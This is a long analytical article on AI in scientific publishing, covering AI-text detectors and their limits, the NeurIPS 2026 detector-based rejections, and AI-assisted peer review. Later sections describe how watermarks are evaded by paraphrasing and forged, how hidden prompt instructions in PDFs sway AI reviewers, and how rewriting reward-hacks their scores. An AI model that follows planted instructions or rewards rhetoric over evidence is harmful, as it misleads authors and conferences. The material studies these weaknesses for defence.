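Paper mills can also use real data. In *PLOS Biology* in 2025, Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used NHANES, a free American health survey, to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in the first ten months of 2024. The survey has so many variables that anyone who tests enough pairs will find some links by chance. Suchak and colleagues suspected that mills and AI tools were involved, though they couldn't prove it for any one paper. These papers have real data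 and can have real references, so a reviewer who checks only those will find nothing wrong. A mill's customers may also be able to produce such papers themselves with a chatbot and a public dataset.

### The cases nobody notices

The known cases are a poor sample of machine-made papers. Developers choose which successes to announce, and the team behind AI Scientist-v2 said it aimed to get at least one paper through review, but did not measure how often the system could do so. The undisclosed papers that are discovered are mostly by careless authors. A competent machine-made paper that passed review under a person's name would appear in neither group. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a demonstration of what AI can do as a measure of how common it is.

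Roughly 50 accepted NeurIPS papers had invented references, but the number with AI-written bibliographies depends on how often such bibliographies contain an invented reference. If 56% do, the same proportion as Agents4Science submissions with a suspicious reference, the estimate is about 90 papers. If only 5% do, it is 1,000, or a fifth of the programme. That share falls as more authors check their references, so the same 50 papers could correspond to a growing number of undetected cases.

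## Whether machine-written text can be detected

Made-up references are the easiest sign of machine writing to spot, but an author can remove them by checking every reference, which leaves only the wording to judge. People who use chatbots a lot can often recognise machine-written prose, but no venue can ask several of them to read every submission. Institutions that want to know whether AI wrote a text therefore use AI-text detectors.

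Early detectors deserved their bad reputation. Indicator quotes a 2023 comparison of 14 tools that found them "neither accurate nor reliable". The best commercial detectors have improved greatly since then, and in 2026 a NeurIPS track rejected papers based largely on the results of one.

### Classifiers and watermarks

To build a trained classifier, a developer trains a neural network to tell texts by people from texts by language models. The network scores each new text, and the detector flags those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are trained on very large collections that pair human texts with machine-written counterparts. The pairing presumably teaches the network to respond to style instead of topic.

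Other detectors need no examples of machine writing. They use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Text whose words are mostly predictable has low perplexity. Language models tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity can be a sign that a machine wrote the text, though people can write predictable prose too.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's developer adds on purpose. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, describe a popular scheme, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words):

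1. Before the model writes a token, a pseudo-random generator uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. The model picks its next token from the green list most of the time.
3. A detector that knows the generator reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-token passage by a person will contain about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. Fewer than one in 100 million such passages would contain 140 or more by chance. A developer who uses a watermark can therefore calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from samples.

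Watermarks only help if all the major models have them, because otherwise an author can switch to one that doesn't. Paraphrasing also weakens them. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages with another model, the share the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or text quality, but only 70% got high marks for preserving the content (83% with a second paraphrasing model). That loss of content would matter more in a research paper than in spam.

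The team also forged the watermark, so that the detector flagged text the watermarked model hadn't written. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search the store for matches, but this approach has a similar weakness. If a teacher asked the model to paraphrase a student's own essay, the search would then find a match for the original.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, however clever:

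AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different human and machine writing are. It is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates machine-written text from human-written text. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

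The formula follows from the definition of TV, which implies that the share of machine texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. The detection rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average detection rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector could catch at a 1% false positive rate |
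|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more to a venue that plans to reject papers. Where the ceiling on AUROC is 0.875, a detector would still miss about half of machine-written papers if it flagged only 1% of human-written ones.

The theorem doesn't specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that larger models came closer to human text. They expected detection to keep getting harder as models improved. That hasn't clearly happened with ordinary chatbot prose, perhaps because developers train chatbots to give polished, helpful answers rather than to write like the average person.

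The theorem also implies that TV must be large whenever a detector performs well. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated peer reviews and flagged none of the human ones. Apart from sampling error, TV between those two sets of reviews must be at least 0.98.

### What a longer text adds

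Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample to work with, such as the many posts on a social media account. If the samples are independent, the TV between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, even if single samples are hard to tell apart. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample value, so halving that value quadruples the number needed.

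Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55% of machine-written sentences and 45% of human ones, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. A guess based on one sentence would be right 55% of the time. A guess based on how often the habit appears in 100 independent sentences would be right about 84% of the time, and with 400 sentences, about 98%.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the two results don't conflict, because one limits what a given amount of text can reveal and the other shows how much more text would help. The second is hard to apply to a research paper because the paper's sentences share an author. If that author happens to have the habit that the detector associates with machines, all 400 sentences will wrongly suggest that a machine wrote them. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for samples that aren't independent, but no amount of text helps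 if the detector relies on a wrong assumption about how this person writes.

Schnell also argues that the theorem treats human writing as one distribution, when a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write very differently. Machine text also varies with the model and the instructions. A general detector has to separate every kind of human writing from every kind of machine writing, including kinds its developers never tested.

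### Error rates in recent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) was probably the first large independent test of the new commercial detectors. It compared four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and as many machine texts, according to Pangram's *Case Studies*. Only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), so one detector's results are a poor guide to another's.

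Four tests from 2026 cover both Pangram and GPTZero. The research organisation Epoch AI used blogs, fiction and scientific writing from before ChatGPT, and The Decoder reports its results. Saha and colleagues used peer reviews. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published papers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, ran a smaller check on mixed texts.

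| Test | Human text wrongly flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Unedited machine text missed (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 495 human passages | 0% / 0% | At most 0.7% for either |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | 0% / 1% | 1.7% / 4.2% |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% / 0% | 2.6% / 15.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, 200 human texts | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These results refute the claim that nobody can detect machine writing any more, but they are weaker evidence of how rare false positives are. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 of them. To confirm a false positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 human texts without an error. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays,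 which would take about 75,000 error-free texts to confirm. Saha and colleagues also warn that Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on the reviews in their test.

AI-edited text is harder to classify. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of real abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for permitted editing, though their instructions asked for a rewrite and not just corrected grammar. In Saha's study, where a model was told to polish human reviews while preserving their content, the detectors classified only 3.1% and 3.4% as AI-written. Edits in the style of a grammar checker caused no such problem.

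The results differ partly because the studies counted different labels. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Mixed", and Saha and colleagues left that label out of the 3% figures. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate was very low for the "AI" label but much higher when "Mixed" also counted as a positive. A venue that permits some AI editing has to decide how to treat "Mixed" before it looks at any results.

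Detection rates vary even more when text is deliberately disguised. After a commercial rewriting service processed the machine-written abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. But when Saha and colleagues disguised machine-written reviews by another method, Pangram still labelled 92.8% as "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero 86.7%. In Epoch AI's test, detection got much worse when a model had samples of a particular author's writing to imitate. A detector's miss rate for disguised text therefore depends on the disguise, and the person choosing the disguise can see which ones work.

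### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers wrote for the TOEFL language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 essays were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

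Liang and colleagues traced much of this to perplexity, since people writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. When they asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that simplifying the American essays raised the false positive rate.

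Those detectors date from 2023, and the bias isn't inevitable. In a study Schnell describes, purpose-built detectors separated human essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and put non-native writers at no disadvantage. The detection company Turnitin says it finds a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most of the tests in the table above don't settle whether Pangram and GPTZero have this bias. Karr and colleagues, for instance, didn't examine multilingual writers separately.

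Even an unbiased detector could flag second-language authors more often than others, because they have more reason to let a model rewrite their English. Those flags would be correct, and the venue would have to decide whether to penalise this use of a model.

Karr and colleagues also found large differences between fields. Among abstracts from 2023–2025 that they hadn't altered, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. But Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013–2015 in any field, so most of the recent flags probably reflect AI use, unless people have begun to write more like chatbots.

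### How many flagged papers are human

Flags for AI writing, like o3's warnings about fabrication, can be mostly wrong when the base rate is low, as Schnell shows for classrooms. Take a detector that catches 90% of machine-written papers:

| False positive rate | Share of flagged papers that people wrote, if 1% of submissions are machine-written | The same, if 30% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |
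| 1% | 52% | 3% |
| 5% | 85% | 11% |

Even a mediocre detector can be right about most of the papers it flags if AI writing is common among submissions, but if AI writing is rare, a false positive rate of just 1% means that about half the flags are wrong. A score such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't avoid this problem. It may be a similarity measure or the share of sentences that look machine-written, and it is the probability that a machine wrote the text only if the vendor calibrated it for the actual share of AI-written submissions.

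### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026 its chairs required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and to declare how they had used it. In June, NeurIPS (2026) published the chairs' account of checking the submissions with Pangram.

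By default, Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% means that every window looked at least partly machine-written. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

The chairs thought this surprisingly high and compared it with other venues. The comparison included 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, accepted in 2022. Those papers came out before ChatGPT, so any flags would have been false positives.

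| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

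A large window can count as AI-generated because of a few machine-written sentences, so the chairs ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They based their decisions on the smaller windows:

| Score | Other condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection, normally without appeal | 77 |
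| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another desk rejection | The same | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or nothing | The same | 22 |
| 80–90% | None | Desk rejection unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

The first three rows add up to 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. The row of 77 includes only some of the roughly 123 papers that scored 90% or more, presumably because the chairs counted the rest in the second row, whose conditions many of them also met. The 123 papers in the last row are a different group that happens to be the same size. Their authors had until 15 June to show from the document's version history that the substance came before the AI edits. NeurIPS published its account before that deadline, so the account doesn't include outcomes for these cases.

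### How far to trust the rule

The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag at most about one paper if people had written all 969. But the rate may not apply here, because the audits tested different texts with different settings and measured errors on single passages rather than on whole papers judged by a four-row rule.

The FAccT papers come closest to a direct check. There were no false positives among 159 papers, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, which would mean 18 wrongly flagged papers in a pool of 969. The comparison also used the default windows, while the decisions relied on 100-word windows, and shorter windows give a detector less text to assess. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* reports that commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, and Turnitin recommends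 at least 300. FAccT had also accepted these papers, so they may be better written than the average submission.

Requiring a flag on most of a paper's windows protects authors from false flags, but how much depends on whether those errors are independent. Saha and colleagues point out that their 3% rate for polished reviews is effectively a rate per window. If errors were independent, a merely polished paper would almost never have half its windows flagged. If instead an author's style caused Pangram to flag either every window or none, the rate for whole papers would also be 3%, or about 30 papers if all the authors had used AI only for polishing. The true rate is probably much closer to zero than to 3%, but Saha and colleagues have no evidence on how strongly the errors are correlated.

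The same problem affects two of the chairs' extra conditions. A second flagged paper by the same author adds little evidence if the author's natural style triggered both flags. Under the second row, such an author could lose two papers with no appeal. In the third row, the chairs treated a declaration of no AI use as a reason for suspicion, though an honest author would have made the same declaration as one who lied. The machine learning conference ICML was more cautious when it looked for AI use in reviews. It avoided general-purpose detectors and had a person verify every flag, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

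The chairs ran two small tests. In one, ChatGPT wrote ten position papers, and with 100-word windows, seven scored 90% or more and all ten scored at least 70%. Seven out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. This test measured only how many AI-written papers the rule would miss, not how often it would falsely accuse an author.

The other test was more relevant. The chairs took 100-word passages from ten FAccT papers and had a model edit, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, and it never flagged a passage if AI had written 20% or less of it. But a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

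Despite these weaknesses, the chairs were very likely right about most of the papers. The share of position papers scoring 100% on the default windows rose from 8.2% to 28.2% in a year, and people's natural style doesn't change that fast. Even if 18 of the 178 rejections were mistakes, 90% would be correct. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the penalty. One reader of a blog post about the case said that even one error in 10,000 "is large if your career is at stake". A desk rejection harms an author less than a finding of misconduct would, though these rejections imply that the author broke a rule.

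The chairs also appear to have let many AI-written papers through. With the smaller windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600, scored 50% or more, but the chairs acted against 301. Under their rules, they must have spared the other 300 or so because those papers scored below 80% and declared some AI use.

### Machine-written words and human ideas

The blogger Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, examined the NeurIPS decision with a simple model that assumes the detector is almost perfect. It has three types of author:

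- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- Type B authors leave both the thinking and the writing largely to AI.
- Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

The detector flags papers by Type B and Type C authors alike, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from a Type B author is roughly B/(B + C). If 40% of authors are Type B and 20% are Type C, that probability is two in three. Suppose that wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper does twice as much harm as accepting an unacceptable one. Rejecting flagged papers is then worthwhile only if the probability exceeds two in three, which is exactly where this venue stands. If Type C authors were 25% and Type B still 40%, the probability would fall to 62%, and the flag alone would not justify rejection.

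This calculation now depends almost entirely on how many authors are Type C and how much harm it does to reject them, rather than on the detector's error rate, and improving the detector wouldn't tell us either. The chairs reply that reviewers can't tell Type B from Type C, so authors who let AI write for them pass on the work of checking. They also think AI writing has little benefit in a position paper, where the argument is the contribution. Their rule is reasonable for this track, but it would be harder to defend for a paper whose main contribution is an experiment. Jessica doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as the flood of questionable papers does.

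Good commercial detectors usually catch unedited chatbot prose, so the common premise that machine writing is now undetectable is only partly true. They are much less consistent when a person and a model have both worked on the text, and a determined author can often evade them. No detector can determine from the wording where an idea came from or whether anyone collected the data. If a researcher wrote up the invented results from *BadScientist* in their own words, a detector would be correct to classify the text as human-written.

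### What authors learn from enforcement

An author can usually run the same detector as the venue before submitting. If the venue rejects flagged papers, authors have a reason to keep revising until the flag disappears, whether or not the revisions improve the paper. As Jessica points out, avoiding the phrases and punctuation that detectors associate with AI does not improve the thinking behind the research.

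Detectors also tend to flag the wrong people. In Karr's study, an author who asked a model to improve an abstract and submitted the result was far more likely to be flagged than one who disguised a wholly machine-written abstract. As more authors learn this, the papers detectors catch will increasingly come from people who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide.

The NeurIPS rules did give authors one good reason to declare their AI use. A paper that scored between 50% and 80% on the detector faced rejection only if its authors hadn't declared AI use. But this incentive only works while authors expect a high score, because someone confident of passing the detector gains nothing by declaring.

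There is still little direct evidence of such adaptation. Wang and colleagues found that researchers have documented policies and detectors much better than how authors respond to them. The next round of position papers should provide some evidence, but it will be hard to interpret, because a fall in Pangram scores could mean either that authors have gone back to writing their own papers or that they have become better at disguising machine-written text.

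## What happens when reviewers also use AI

Reviewers, like authors, are tempted to use AI. A chatbot can turn a PDF into a plausible review within minutes, which is attractive to someone with several reviews due the same week.

The consequences depend on how much authority the AI has. It can draft a review that a person then submits, advise the people who review and decide, or make the decision itself. Reviewers already use AI to draft many reviews, often unofficially. Two large conferences have tested AI advice. Few venues let AI decide anything, though at Agents4Science the models' scores determined which papers a human expert read.

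### How many reviews machines write

The best-known figure comes from the company behind the Pangram detector. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the company's new EditLens model on the 75,800 public reviews from ICLR 2026. EditLens sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

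In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained their own detector on human reviews from 2021 and reviews written by a DeepSeek model. They then applied it to samples from later years.

| Reviews | Written in | Detector | Classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 2022 | Shen and Wang | 0 of 1,887 |
| ICLR 2024 | 2023 | Shen and Wang | 133 of 1,818 (7%) |
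| ICLR 2025 | 2024 | Shen and Wang | 392 of 1,961 (20%) |
| ICLR 2026 | 2025 | Pangram | 15,899 of 75,800 (21%) |
| Nature Communications | 2024 | Shen and Wang | 8 of 460 (2%) |
| Nature Communications | 2025 | Shen and Wang | 50 of 406 (12%) |

The two ICLR figures of about 20% describe reviews written a year apart, so they don't confirm each other. Either reviewers' use of AI levelled off or, more likely, the detectors have different thresholds. The growth in Shen and Wang's own figures is better evidence of the trend, because they used the same method throughout.

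The hardest reviews to classify are those in which a person made the judgements and a model rewrote the text. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) tested whether detectors could separate human, AI-rewritten and fully AI-generated reviews, using 5,430 reviews deliberately made difficult. It scored detectors by macro-F1, which combines missed and false flags for each category and averages the results over all three. A perfect score is 100%. The best earlier detector scored 59%, and the paper's own scored 82% after training on examples designed to fool it.

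Some of the 21% may therefore be human judgements reworded by AI. Roughly 30% of ICLR 2026 reviews showed AI involvement without being fully AI-generated. If detectors misclassify 3% of these as fully AI-generated, the rate Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews, the error adds only about one percentage point to the total. It could add much more if reviewers rewrite as heavily as in Li's test.

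AI-written reviews also differ in their verdicts. Emi found that the more AI a review contained, the higher the score it gave, and argued that these reviewers must be leaving their judgement to AI as well as their wording. That doesn't quite follow, since people who use AI this way might be more lenient anyway. But Wang and colleagues describe other evidence that the effect matters, from a study of ICLR 2024 by Russo Latona and colleagues. Papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers without one, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers.

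### Why reviewers do it

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR's submissions grew by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. They then rose from 11,603 to 19,525, roughly quadrupling in three years. Before most of this growth, authors at the 2023 ACL meeting had already flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor, mostly for vague criticism.

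Some reviewers also have little choice about taking part. ICML requires every submission to name a qualified author who will review for the conference, and it may reject all of that person's papers if they neglect the job. This produces a lot of reviewers, but some may submit a review just to avoid the penalty, without reading the paper.

### Rules, and how conferences enforced them

Conferences disagree about how much AI use to allow in reviewing. In 2025, NeurIPS and FAccT prohibited AI for the core tasks of reviewing, while ICLR permits it with disclosure. For 2026, ICML offered two policies. Policy A banned language models altogether, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, but then had to review under it themselves.

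To catch people who broke Policy A, ICML hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the right pair by accident. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the share of Policy A reviews must have been higher. The trap was also easy to avoid, because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and worked only on people who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer into their review.

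ICLR (2025) instead used detectors only to pick out suspicious reviews, and acted only if an area chair found concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers responsible for such faults could lose their own submissions. ICML's rule punishes reviewers for breaking a promise, even if their reviews are good. Punishing bad reviews, as ICLR does, is closer to what authors care about, but it gives area chairs, who are already busy, more to check.

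### Advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR had earlier tried using AI to improve reviews written by people. Thakkar and colleagues describe an experiment in which the organisers randomly divided papers into three groups, where none, half or all of the reviews could receive AI feedback. The system checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

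Reviewers submitted 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of them received feedback, which cost about 50 cents per review. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't get any, mostly because they didn't need it. With those included, the update rate was at least 22%, still 13 points above the control group.

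Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Nobody measured whether they were more accurate. The system was designed not to add new criticisms, so it could help a reviewer explain an objection but couldn't help find a fatal error the reviewer had missed.

### A machine review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. They took less than a day to produce, and OpenAI covered the cost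 of under $1 per paper.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating a human or an AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests better research design | +0.49 |
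| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, possibly because a review without a score can't get a paper rejected. Answering was also voluntary. Respondents' written comments most often criticised the AI for poor judgement of novelty and significance. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

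Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The system caught 64% of them, while the same kind of model given a single prompt caught 43%. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but 45% of those in significance. These rates are well above the quarter to a third that medical reviewers caught, but a language model both made the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Real errors seem to be harder to find. In a 2025 test on 91 errors that authors had confirmed, no model found more than 21%.

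### Whether the criticisms are right

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of all three, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the best human. The AI reviewers were wrong more often, but their correct criticisms were more likely to be important and well supported. About a quarter of their points were ones no human had raised.

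This is the strongest evidence that AI can review well, and it comes from outside computer science. However, the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a longer list will include more trivial points. All 82 papers had also been published, so the study can't show whether AI would have rejected a paper that deserved it.

Dycke and Gurevych tested this more directly, in a study that Wang and colleagues describe. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted AI papers. In 391 of them, the edit broke the support for one of the paper's claims, and in the rest it left the argument intact. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The systems in this test differed from AAAI's, so the results don't contradict each other. A model can also describe a flaw and still give a good score, as the reviewers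 in *BadScientist* did with papers they suspected of fabrication. That is a good reason to read an AI's criticisms and ignore its score.

### Better scores without better science

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether an author could raise an AI reviewer's score by having another model rewrite the paper. They tried 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model on 60 ICLR submissions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at about 25 cents per paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results didn't support.

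Other studies report larger gains. In one that Wang and colleagues cite, a system repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing the evidence. It succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by 1.21 points on average. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewriting abstracts worked on more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. The lower rate for borderline papers is reassuring, because an extra point matters most near the cut-off.

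*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) warns that most of this research looks for rewrites that work and so emphasises the successes. Baumann's average includes the rewrites that lowered scores, so 0.45 is probably closer to what one careless attempt achieves, and 1.21 is probably closer to what a persistent author can achieve. Human reviewers respond to good presentation too, and a clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher score.

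The evidence that AI reviewers prefer machine-written text is less direct. In Baumann's study, GPT reviewers tended to reward GPT rewrites more than Claude reviewers did. In the study of abstracts, plain rewriting succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones, perhaps because the AI-written ones already had the features the reviewer scored highly. Emi found the opposite at ICLR, where papers with more AI text got lower scores, but most of those scores came from people, and the papers may have been worse.

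### Many reviewers, one model

A panel of reviewers is useful because its members notice different things. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, even though the three models used came from different companies. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

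The cost of such agreement is easy to calculate. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average score is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.4, three AI reviewers are worth 1.7 independent ones, ten are worth 2.2, and no number is worth more than 2.5. The true value of ρ is unknown, because some of the agreement between AI reviewers reflects real quality. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but a conference that replaced three people with three runs of one model would probably lose much of the benefit of having a panel.

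Baumann and colleagues offer some evidence that AI scores are less informative than human scores. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, while the average AI score did so 71% of the time. But area chairs saw these scores before deciding, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. The figures also measure agreement with the area chairs' decisions, which may have been wrong.

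### Hidden instructions

Some authors have used concealed text in their preprints to ask AI reviewers for a favourable assessment or particular comments. According to Wang and colleagues, an audit in July 2025 found 18 such preprints on arXiv. That is a tiny number for arXiv, but there may be others that nobody has found.

ICML's trap relied on the same weakness. In its tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Attacks may succeed less often, because a model may be less likely to praise a bad paper than to include a harmless phrase. Hidden instructions have still raised scores in controlled studies, though the effect varied widely between models.

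Conferences can defend themselves against hidden text fairly well. Software can compare what a person sees on the page with what a model would read, and Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences reject papers caught with hidden instructions. Ordinary rewriting is harder to stop because it leaves no hidden text to find. It also doesn't break the rules, since authors are allowed to use AI to improve their prose.

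### A judge that authors can consult first

If a conference uses a commercial model to review papers, an author can get a review from the same model the same day, revise the paper, and try again. With human reviewers, an author usually waits months for one set of reviews, and the next venue will choose different reviewers.

Suppose that rewriting a paper shifts its AI score up or down at random, typically by half a point. An author who tries ten versions and keeps the best will gain about 0.77 points on average. How much of that gain remains when the paper is scored again depends on how consistent the reviewer is. If the model gives each version the same score every time, the author keeps the whole gain. If half of the variance in scores is chance that changes with every reading, the author keeps only about 0.38 points. Consistency is one of the main attractions of AI review, but it also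 makes this kind of optimisation more effective.

Keeping the model or its instructions secret helps a little. But Wang and colleagues point out that models share preferences, so a tactic that works on one often works on another. A conference could also test its AI reviewer against authors who adapt to it, instead of only on a fixed set of old papers.

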